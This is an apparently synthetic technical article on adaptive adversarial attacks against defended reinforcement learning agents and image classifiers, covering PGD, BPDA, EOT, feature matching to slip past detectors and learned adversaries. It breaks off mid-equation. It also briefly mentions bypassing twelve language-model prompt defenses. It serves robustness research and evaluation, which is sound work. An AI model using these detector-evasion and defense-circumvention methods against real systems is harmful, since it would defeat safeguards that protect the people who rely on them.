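# Adaptive Attacks on Defended Reinforcement Learning Policies

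## What an adaptive attack is, and what changes when the target acts over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Such agents play video games and Go, control simulated robots and steer vehicles. A neural network usually makes their decisions, and a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can cause a large and harmful change in its output. Since 2017, researchers have used this weakness to attack agents and have proposed defenses.

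How much a test reveals about a defense depends on the attack used. An oblivious attack is computed as if the defense were not there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the usual definition of an adaptive attack, which is one that the attacker constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. Many defenses for image classifiers stopped the attacks their inventors tried but failed against adaptive ones. Testing a defended agent is harder, because an agent acts many times in a row and each action changes what comes next.

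### Policies, episodes and observation attacks

Consider a car that must stop behind a stationary truck. Ten times a second its computer receives an observation, consisting of the car's speed and a radar reading of the distance ahead. A policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action: how hard to brake. Car and road then pass into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, perhaps a small positive number for each moment of smooth travel and a penalty of 100 for a collision. The run from first radar contact to standstill or crash is one episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return:

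$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count less. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return. Test-time attacks begin after training, when the weights no longer change. The agent under attack is called the victim, and the attacker usually tries to lower its return.

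In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies only the radar reading. The policy computes the braking force from the false distance, but that force acts on the car at its true distance from the truck. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares this with noise in a satellite-navigation reading, which does not move the car. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also covers attackers who alter the true state, the action or the reward.

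Without a limit, the attacker could show the policy an empty road. Threat models therefore set a budget, ε (epsilon), usually the largest change the attacker may make to any single number in the observation. If ε is half a meter for the radar, a true distance of 20 meters may appear as anything from 19.5 to 20.5. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) applies the budget to each step separately, as most work does, so the attacker on the car can use the full budget ten times a second.

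Very small changes to the input can sharply lower a policy's score. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games, changing each pixel by at most ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In many cases ε = 0.001, a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to record, cut the score by half or more. Their technique, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input and then, in a single step, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a classifier, the loss measures disagreement with the true label. A game frame has no true label, so Huang and colleagues treated the action the policy rated highest as correct and changed the input to make the policy less likely to choose it.

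Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since Aleksander Mądry and colleagues popularized it, replaces the one large step with many small ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update in this form, with the notation slightly shortened:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{k}}J(x^{k})\big)\Big)$$

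The true observation is $x$, the attacker's $k$-th attempt is $x^k$, the loss is $J$ and the step size is $\alpha$. The operator $\Pi$ moves any coordinate outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Despite its name, the method increases the loss. In the car example, the attacker raises the radar reading a little, recomputes how the braking force responds, and repeats until the total increase reaches half a meter.

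All of this requires a useful gradient, which can be missing even when nobody intended a defense. The deep Q-network, one of the three algorithms that Huang and colleagues attacked, estimates a value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A slight change to a frame rarely changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a softened version of the policy, which gives each action a probability that increases with its value, and applied the result to the original policy.

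### How the defenses for classifiers fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose inventors had claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which they classify as shattered (missing), stochastic (random), and vanishing or exploding (numerically useless). Such gradients make gradient attacks fail even though harmful inputs exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, each under the original paper's threat model.

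Shattered gradients arise when a defense contains an operation without a usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually yields the very same row, and the gradient is zero. The inventors had devised an attack for such encodings, and it left the classifier 50% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy to 0% at the same budget with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the troublesome component and $f$ the network behind it. The attacker runs the real $g$ forwards, and substitutes a smooth function that resembles it when computing the gradient backwards. If $g$ changes its input only a little, as a denoiser does, the substitute can be the identity function, which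 gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

When a defense has no useful gradient, the attacker can compute its output with the real defense and estimate the gradient with a smooth approximation. In experiments, using the approximation for both worked far less well or not at all.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use random numbers. The gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. One ICLR defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors attacked a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over the full range as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues took accuracy to 0.0% with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average effect of the attack:

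$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here $r$ is the defense's random draw, and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are samples that the attacker draws from the same distribution. A change that does harm on average over many draws will probably do harm on the next one too. A small number of samples can be enough for the averaging. Ten per step gave useful gradients against a defense that switched off neurons at random.

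Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. The gradient of such a chain is a product of many factors, so it can shrink towards zero or grow too large to use. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans each image with a generative model before classification, has this structure. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the loop and reduced accuracy to 9%. They describe another remedy, a change of variable, in which the attacker searches only among inputs that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

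The two defenses that did not depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked examples. The better-known version kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. That is far below the 95% an ordinary network reaches on clean images, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it below the accuracy its inventors had claimed.

After 2018, most people who proposed defenses began to include their own adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defenses it selected from leading conferences, most of which had already undergone an attempted adaptive evaluation. The original evaluations often had simple flaws. One defense, an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, had been tested with only ten small steps of PGD. Tripling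 the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack and adding a newer one lowered it to 0%. Another defense averages the network's answers over random blends of the input with other images, but the original adaptive attack did not model the blending. An attack that did so with EOT lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, about what adversarial training achieved without the blending (42.5%).

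The term "circumvented" covers a range of outcomes. One defense, which discards pixels at random and reconstructs the image, still had 15% accuracy after the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues judged its underlying network somewhat robust.

Detectors call for another tool. A detector tries to flag attacked inputs, typically because they produce unusual values inside the network, and leaves the classifying to others. Feature matching exploits the fact that the detector only inspects certain values. The attacker picks a clean input $x^{*}$ that leads to a different output, and searches within the budget for an attacked input $x'$ that imitates it internally:

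$$\min_{x'}\;\big\|z(x')-z(x^{*})\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $z$ is the internal values or output scores that the detector inspects. If the match is close, the detector accepts the attacked input as ordinary, and the model makes the wrong decision. Against a detector that compared a classifier's scores with and without added noise, this attack reduced accuracy to 17%. Tramèr and colleagues then added EOT to average over the noise, which reduced accuracy to 0%. For the car, $x^{*}$ might be a reading from an open road, where the policy is right not to brake.

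Some later defenses re-optimize themselves for every input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that none of those they examined significantly improved on static defenses. The pattern recurred for language models when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defenses against malicious prompts, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

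### The fallback rule

An attacker who knows the defense can always ignore that knowledge and launch the oblivious attack. Knowledge therefore cannot make the best available attack worse. If $A$ is the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, $o$ an oblivious attack in that set, and $V(a)$ the victim's average return under attack $a$, then

$$\min_{a\in A}V(a)\;\le\;V(o)$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into a check for evaluators: adaptive attacks should perform better than any other, and an attacker with full access should do better than one without. Suppose a defended agent scores 200 under an oblivious attack and 300 under an attack labeled adaptive. Since a valid adaptive attack is never weaker than an oblivious one, the search for an adaptive attack has failed, and the test establishes only that the worst-case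 return is 200 or below. Small reversals may be noise, since returns vary from episode to episode, and the comparison makes sense only for the same victim and the same budget. Similar reversals, such as a one-step attack that beats PGD, are warning signs of hidden gradients.

Satisfying the rule does not prove robustness, because a better attack may exist. The return under any one attack is therefore only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return. A certificate provides a lower bound, proved to hold for every attack within a stated budget. A defense is broken if an adaptive attack drives the return down to about the level of an undefended agent, and partially broken if some of the benefit remains. Surviving the attacks that broke earlier defenses is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which states that for any given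 attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

### What is different about agents

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that an attack on an agent has to be measured by how much reward it takes away, because a changed action may take away none. Their example is Pong, the video game in which a paddle returns a ball. A small perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, has no effect on the score. At step 84, when the ball is close, it changes the paddle's movement from up to down, and the agent misses. Similarly, the braking car has room to recover from a wrong action 200 meters from the truck, but very little at 20 meters. An evaluation that counts changed actions without measuring return therefore doesn't show whether the attack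 succeeded.

Since some steps matter much more than others, the attacker gains by choosing when to attack. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ combinations of steps to attack, far too many to try. Lin and colleagues instead attacked only when the policy's probability for its favorite action exceeded that for its least favorite by more than a threshold. They assumed that a strong preference indicates a step that matters. In five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter of the attacks. Attacking less often also gives a detector fewer attacks to find.

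Errors also compound. If the radar reading is half a meter too long, the car brakes slightly late, reaches the next step slightly too fast, and then receives another false reading. Zhang and colleagues show that this can happen without a neural network. Their agent crosses a small grid using an exact table of best actions, and the attacker can only misreport the agent's position as a neighboring cell. The agent reaches the target and earns a reward of 1 when it isn't attacked, but it repeatedly runs into a trap under the best attack.

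McMahan and colleagues built a similar ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava and let the attacker tamper only in two regions at the grid's edges. The best observation attack lowered the victim's expected return from 3 to −100. They then computed a second policy that accounted for the attacker. It passed between the two regions and still earned the full 3. Unlike a classifier, an agent can sometimes defend itself by avoiding places where an attacker can tamper with its observations.

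Attacks that do as much harm as possible at each step miss such chains. Sun and colleagues call these attacks myopic because they keep the agent from its best action at the current step, whereas the strongest attack leads it step by step into a trap. The difference can be large. Zhang and colleagues report that on two simulated running robots, a strong earlier attack made the robot stop and earn less than a tenth of its normal reward, while their far-sighted attack made it run in the wrong direction and earn a large negative return.

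Defended agents show the same gap. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simple per-step and timed attacks had little effect on adversarially trained policies, but an attack that accounts for the sequence of steps substantially reduced their return. PGD at every step can therefore be a weak test even when it handles each component of a defense, with BPDA and EOT where necessary, because it optimizes each perturbation without accounting for its effect on later steps.

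Planning the best attack on a fixed victim is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Once the victim's weights stop changing, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. In the formulation that Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker in true state $s$ chooses a false observation $\hat{s}$ from the permitted set. The victim's policy $\pi$ answers with action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\hat{s})$, and the world moves on to a new state $s'$. From the attacker's side, the probability of reaching $s'$ is

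$$\hat{p}(s'\mid s,\hat{s})=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

and the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Its optimal policy is the strongest observation attack that exists within the budget. For the car, it would be a rule that fixes which distance to display at every combination of true speed and true distance. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) applies the same reduction to two-player games, where the attacker is an opponent who influences the victim only by moving.

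A defense may use memory, for example by averaging the last ten radar readings or keeping a running score of suspicion. A false reading then continues to have effects after the attacker has stopped, and an attack that considers only the current observation misses them. Memory can help the defender, since earlier readings may expose one that does not fit, and Zhang and colleagues found that policies with a recurrent memory could be more robust. But McMahan and colleagues show that if the victim uses a finite stretch of history, the attacker only needs to track the same stretch, although this makes the attacker's search larger.

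A learned adversary is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. It needs no gradients from the victim and only has to run the victim and record what happens, so a defense that only obscures gradients does not stop it. Its weak point is that it has to search for a good attack. For problems with finitely many states and actions, McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, while even approximating the best defense against observation attacks is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. When the observations are camera images, however, Sun and colleagues note that learning the false observation directly becomes intractable in practice.

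Learned attackers are also sensitive to their training settings, so the failure of one is weak evidence that a defense works. For this reason, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results against 2,328 attackers for each method and environment, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in the earlier evaluations it lists.

### What the attacker may know

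Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works and make security depend only on small secrets such as keys. Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal or hold back, from the network's weights to its random numbers. For agents, the list also includes the environment and the defense's memory.

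| What the attacker may know | What the knowledge makes possible |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights of policy and defense ("white-box" access) | PGD on the complete system, with BPDA where needed |
| Training algorithm, training data or simulator | Training a similar policy and carrying its attacks over to the victim |
| Answers to queries (action probabilities, or only the chosen action) | Learned adversaries and other searches without gradients |
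| Distribution of the defense's random draws | EOT |
| The random draws themselves | An attack fitted to the exact noise of the current step |
| True state and reward at each step | Timing and planning |
| Contents of the defense's memory | Predicting how a false observation will affect later steps |

Attacks are generally weaker when the attacker knows less about the target policy, but they are often still harmful. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another policy trained for the same game with a different algorithm. These perturbations did less damage than attacks with full access to the target, but the damage was still significant in most games.

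Many defenses for agents depend on random draws. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh noise at every decision qualifies, provided that its distribution is public. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. An agent that acts hundreds of times in an episode gives the attacker many chances to do this.

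Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power because a defense that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second.

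## Input transformations and training methods that hide gradients

Rounding is the simplest way to remove a gradient. Suppose the braking car rounds its radar reading to the nearest meter before the policy sees it. A distance of 20.3 meters becomes 20, and so does 20.31, so a slight change to the reading does nothing to the braking force. Rounding to bins of width $w$ is the function

$$T(x)=w\cdot\operatorname{round}(x/w)$$

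Its slope is zero inside every bin and undefined at the edges. If $J$ is the attacker's loss as a function of what the policy sees, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}J(T(x))=J'(T(x))\cdot T'(x)=0$$

PGD moves by the sign of this number, so it never leaves its starting point.

BPDA replaces $T'(x)$ with 1 and leaves $J'(T(x))$, which measures how the braking force would change if the displayed 20 were slightly larger. That slope is not zero, so the attacker can follow it upwards until the reading passes 20.5 and the policy receives 21. From a true distance of 20.3, a budget of 0.5 meters lets the reading reach 20.8, and rounding enlarges the error to 0.7 meters. From a true distance of 19.9, the same budget only raises the reading to 20.4, which still rounds to 20, so the attack has no effect.

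### Rounding, clustering and denoising for simulated robots

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested such defenses on five standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The tasks involve three walking or hopping robots (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), a pendulum that the agent must balance, and a jointed arm (Reacher). The first defense rounds each number in the observation. The second, vector quantization, replaces the whole observation with the nearest entry in a list of 100,000 to 500,000 typical observations, which a clustering algorithm builds during training. The third is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct the clean observation from an attacked one. The agents train with rounding or quantization in place, but the autoencoder is added only after they have trained.

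The theoretical argument for these defenses is a bound on the return that an attack can take away. When the same transformation $T$ is present in training and in use, it reads

$$\max_{s}\big[V(s)-V_{\text{attacked}}(s)\big]\;\le\;\zeta\,\max_{s}\max_{\tilde{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}\|T(s)-T(\tilde{s})\|_2$$

where $V$ is the expected return from state $s$, $\tilde{s}$ is a false observation within the budget, and $\zeta$ is a constant. A transformation that maps true and false observations to nearly the same point therefore limits the damage. Luu and colleagues do not turn the bound into a number, so it is a reason for hope and not a certificate. They also count it as a strength that rounding and quantization are not differentiable. To Athalye and colleagues that is a shattered gradient, and they had already bypassed the rounding of pixel values in image classifiers with BPDA.

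Luu and colleagues ran five attacks, each in an oblivious version that ignores the transformation and an informed version that accounts for it. One adds random noise. Three use ten steps of PGD at each time step. Of these, Action Diff changes the policy's action as much as possible, while Min Q and Robust Sarsa push the policy towards actions with a low estimated value. The fifth, PA-AD, is the learned adversary of Sun and colleagues. In the informed version of the gradient attacks, the backward pass treats vector quantization as the identity function, which amounts to BPDA. Luu and colleagues don't specify a backward pass for rounding. The table gives the average return under PA-AD, with the oblivious result first and the informed one second.

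| Task | No defense, no attack | No defense | Rounding | Vector quantization | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6859 | −962 | 899 → 719 | 4569 → 4103 | 1384 → −154 |
| Hopper | 3476 | 1028 | 1774 → 1521 | 2997 → 2634 | 1499 → 1176 |
| Walker2d | 6242 | 1782 | 5968 → 4019 | 5211 → 5193 | 3280 → 3011 |
| Pendulum | 1000 | 188 | 789 → 223 | 703 → 597 | 489 → 248 |
| Reacher | −3.7 | −21.4 | −17.3 → −19.9 | −14.1 → −14.9 | −14.9 → −15.9 |

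The informed attack broke the autoencoder defense on Ant, Hopper and the pendulum, bringing the return most of the way back to the undefended level. The autoencoder kept part of its benefit on the other two tasks. An autoencoder is a smooth network, so the attacker can differentiate through it without a substitute. A variational autoencoder, which Luu and colleagues also tried, ended with a return of 121 on the pendulum, worse than no defense.

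Rounding seems to help more when the bins are large relative to the attacker's budget. On Walker2d the budget is half a bin, so the attacker can push each number into a neighboring bin at most, and the agent kept a return of 4019. On the pendulum the budget is six bins wide, so the attacker can set the rounded value almost as freely as the original one, and the defense added 35 points out of 1000.

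Vector quantization did best, although it cost the Ant agent about 30% of its return when nobody was attacking (4785 against 6859). Some of the protection may well be real. If every permitted false observation has the same nearest entry in the list as the true one, no attack can change the action, whatever its gradients look like. Let $c_i$ be the entry nearest to the true observation $s$. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ per coordinate cannot reach any other entry $c_j$ if, for every $j$,

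$$\|s-c_j\|_2^2-\|s-c_i\|_2^2\;>\;2\epsilon\,\|c_j-c_i\|_1$$

where the right-hand norm is the sum of the absolute differences. Checking this takes a pass through the list and no gradient. Where the condition fails, an attacker could try the reachable entries one by one and display the most harmful. None of the five attacks does so.

The informed gradient attacks also seem to have been weak. On Reacher with quantization, Action Diff lowered the return to −19.02 when it ignored the defense but only to −15.83 when it took the defense into account. Min Q was also less effective when it accounted for the defense (−16.25 against −18.60). By the fallback rule, the informed search had failed. Action Diff maximizes the difference between the policy's responses to the true and the false observation. When both observations map to the same entry, that difference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient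 is zero even with BPDA. PA-AD did better, but a bad gradient can weaken it too, because in Sun and colleagues' design the trained part only chooses how the victim's action should change, and a gradient method then looks for the observation that produces the change. The test of vector quantization is therefore inconclusive, while rounding failed partially on some tasks and almost completely on others.

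### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Gradients can also become misleading through training alone, with no extra component in front of the network. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network's action is to guess a label, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the time the guess is uniformly random, to encourage exploration. The loss for an image $X$ with true label $y$ and guess $a$ is

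$$-\log\pi(a\mid X)\cdot\mathbb{1}[a=y]$$

A correct guess thus produces the same update as ordinary supervised learning, and a wrong guess produces none. The training resembles supervised learning that skips images at random, and is very different from a task like learning to walk. It ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the supervised classifiers.

Under ordinary PGD, this training appeared to make networks much more robust. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way was 88.5% accurate on clean images, slightly below the 90.7% of its supervised counterpart. After 250 steps of PGD, with the change to the whole image limited to a Euclidean norm of 7.0, it was still 56% accurate, while the supervised network was only 5% accurate.

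Zou and colleagues explain the gap by what happens along the attacker's path. In the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the other network the figure fell to about −0.2, so that one step partly undid the last. If step $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and direction $u_i$, the distance $R$ that the attack has covered satisfies

$$R^2=\sum_i \ell_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}\ell_i\ell_j\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$$

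The second sum is large when the steps agree and small or negative when they conflict. With 250 steps of length 0.3, steps in the same direction could cover a distance of 75, far beyond the budget. Steps in unrelated directions would cover about 4.7, and steps that reverse each other would cancel out. The gradients were also smaller, about 0.1 against 0.6 during the attack, but this probably matters less because Zou and colleagues ran PGD with every gradient rescaled to the same length. They attribute both effects to noise in the training signal, though making twenty times as many passes through the data could be another cause.

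The advantage nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks. Under APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, accuracy was 16.71% with reinforcement learning and 15.42% with supervised training. Under Square, a random search that uses no gradients, the figures were 11.96% and 11.6%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two harder image datasets, the plain reinforcement-learning classifier did slightly worse than the supervised one under the full AutoAttack suite.

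The stronger attack may not deserve all the credit for this. Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget on CIFAR-10 as 7.0 without saying how they measured it, and it can hardly be the budget of the PGD test, in which the weaker attack had already brought the supervised network down to 5%. Another of their results settles the matter. Plain PGD with a limit of 8/255 on each number left the reinforcement-learning classifier at 15.76%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so such a change has a Euclidean length of at most

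$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

All of those harmful images lie within a Euclidean budget of 2.0, so the true accuracy at that budget is about 16% or lower, not the 69% measured with the Euclidean version of PGD. Zou and colleagues also computed attacks on the supervised network and transferred them to the other one, cutting its accuracy to 8.29%, which is further evidence that the plain classifier's apparent robustness does not hold.

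Reinforcement learning had a larger advantage when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination scored 36.27% under APGD-CE, against 24.87% for supervised adversarial training. Under APGD-T, which aims at particular wrong labels, the scores were 35.4% and 21.77%. However, part of this robustness to direct attack comes from hidden gradients. Direct Euclidean PGD left the combined classifier at 48.63%, but images that Zou and colleagues had computed on the supervised, adversarially trained network reduced it to 22.56%. The gain also varies across datasets. On CIFAR-100 the supervised version was ahead under APGD-CE (19.02% against 17.95%), and on ImageNet-100 the combination led by about 1.5 points but lost 12 points on clean images. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for their classifiers might do more damage, so the remaining advantage is provisional.

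These models are classifiers rather than control policies, so their accuracies don't predict an agent's return. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning protects agents in general, since Huang and colleagues used a single gradient step to defeat Atari players that had all learned by reinforcement learning. But a policy network's gradients can conflict in the same way and make an attack fail, and a tester who sees no rounding, noise or denoiser may have no reason to suspect this.

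### Warning signs, restated for return

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients, each a result that could not occur if the attacks were working properly. Such signs can appear in a defense's original evaluation. When the inventors of thermometer encoding tested it with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their direct attack but 67% under attacks transferred from another network. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

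All five can become tests on an agent, with the same victim and, except where the test varies it, the same budget.

| Sign in a classifier | Test on an agent's return |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Attack every observation with one gradient step, then with many. Suspicious if the single step gives the lower return. |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Compute attacks on a separately trained policy and show them to the victim. Suspicious if they lower the return more than gradients through the full defense. |
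| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | At each time step, sample many permitted observations and show the one that the attacker's objective rates most harmful. Suspicious if this beats PGD. |
| Larger budgets do not help | Plot return against ε. Suspicious if the curve levels off well above the return of an agent that sees nothing useful. |
| Unlimited budgets do not reach full success | Remove the limit. Suspicious if the return stays above what the agent earns when it sees one fixed, uninformative observation throughout. |

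The last two rows need a reference point because return has no natural zero. An unlimited attack should make a classifier wrong every time, but a robot may still collect some reward just for staying upright. An attacker without a limit can always freeze the display, so any competent unlimited attack must lower the return at least as far as freezing the display does. The random search in the third row is much stronger than the random noise used by Luu and colleagues, who drew one false observation per time step and showed it whether or not it did harm.

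The first three rows are harder to interpret for agents because PGD maximizes a stand-in for the lost return, such as the change in the current action. If a one-step attack lowers return more than a forty-step attack, the cause may be bad gradients or a bad stand-in. A tester can find out which by saving a set of observations from clean episodes and comparing how much each attack raises its own objective on them. If the one-step attack also raises the objective more, the gradients are at fault. If the forty-step attack raises the objective more but lowers return less, the attack needs a different objective, perhaps one that accounts for later time steps.

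Passing all five tests is weak evidence that a defense doesn't hide gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defense that adds noise of learned strength inside an image classifier and shows none of the five signs. In one comparison on photographs from 100 classes, the noise raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. Under EOT with 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defense. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but caution that it may still miss some hidden gradients.

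## Robot controllers trained to resist attack, tested by learned adversaries

Some defenses train the controller to react less to false observations or cope better with their effects, rather than adding a component between the attacker and the policy at test time, as rounding and denoising do. The trained controller is an ordinary small network with usable gradients, so an attacker rarely needs BPDA or EOT. It is harder to find the sequence of false observations that most reduces return over a whole episode, and since 2020 researchers have trained attackers to do this.

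The experiments use the walking and hopping robots of the previous section, along with Humanoid and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains most of the controllers. It runs the current policy for a while, compares the outcome of each action with what the policy usually achieves from that state, and makes the actions that did better than usual more likely.

### Penalizing changes in the action

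*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal description of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the policy when the true state is $s$. The attacker is a rule $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from this set. The policy chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

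An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may have no such memoryless policy. In their three-state, two-action example, always taking the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. Choosing at random has a value of 50 from all three, whatever state the attacker displays. No memoryless policy matches or beats both of these policies from every state.

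Practical defenses therefore settle for less, usually for a policy whose actions change little within the budget. The justification is another bound on the damage:

$$\max_{s}\big[V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the expected return without an attack, $V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}$ is the return under the strongest attack, and $R$ is the reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01 in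 every state. It motivates a training penalty, but it is too loose to certify how a typical robot will perform under attack.

The penalty is known as SA regularization. For each state, the policy network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$, and PPO adds random variation with a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

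Suppose the car brakes at 40% of full force when the radar shows 20 meters, and at 30% to 55% for readings between 19.5 and 20.5 meters. The penalty then depends on the largest deviation from 40%, which is 15 percentage points, and training reduces that deviation.

Finding the largest deviation is itself a small attack, but a gradient search can't start at $\hat{s}=s$, because the deviation is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues offer two remedies. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step, but may still miss the largest deviation. Convex relaxation passes the whole range of permitted readings through the network, layer by layer, and computes an interval that is certain to contain every possible output, though it may be wider than necessary.

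A weak search during training can fail to find anything for a penalty to act on. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report a mistake in how the original code scaled the SGLD steps. The mistake made the search almost plain gradient ascent early in training, and plain gradient ascent cannot leave a point where the gradient is zero. Most later codebases for robust training were built on the original code and inherited the mistake.

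RADIAL, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the interval to PPO's own loss. PPO assigns each recorded action $a$ an advantage $A$, which is positive if the action did better than usual. RADIAL computes the loss as if the attacker always made good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible:

$$\pi^{wc}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\min_{\mu\in[\underline{\mu},\overline{\mu}]}\mathcal{N}(a;\mu,\Sigma)&\text{if }A>0\\[2pt]\max_{\mu\in[\underline{\mu},\overline{\mu}]}\mathcal{N}(a;\mu,\Sigma)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

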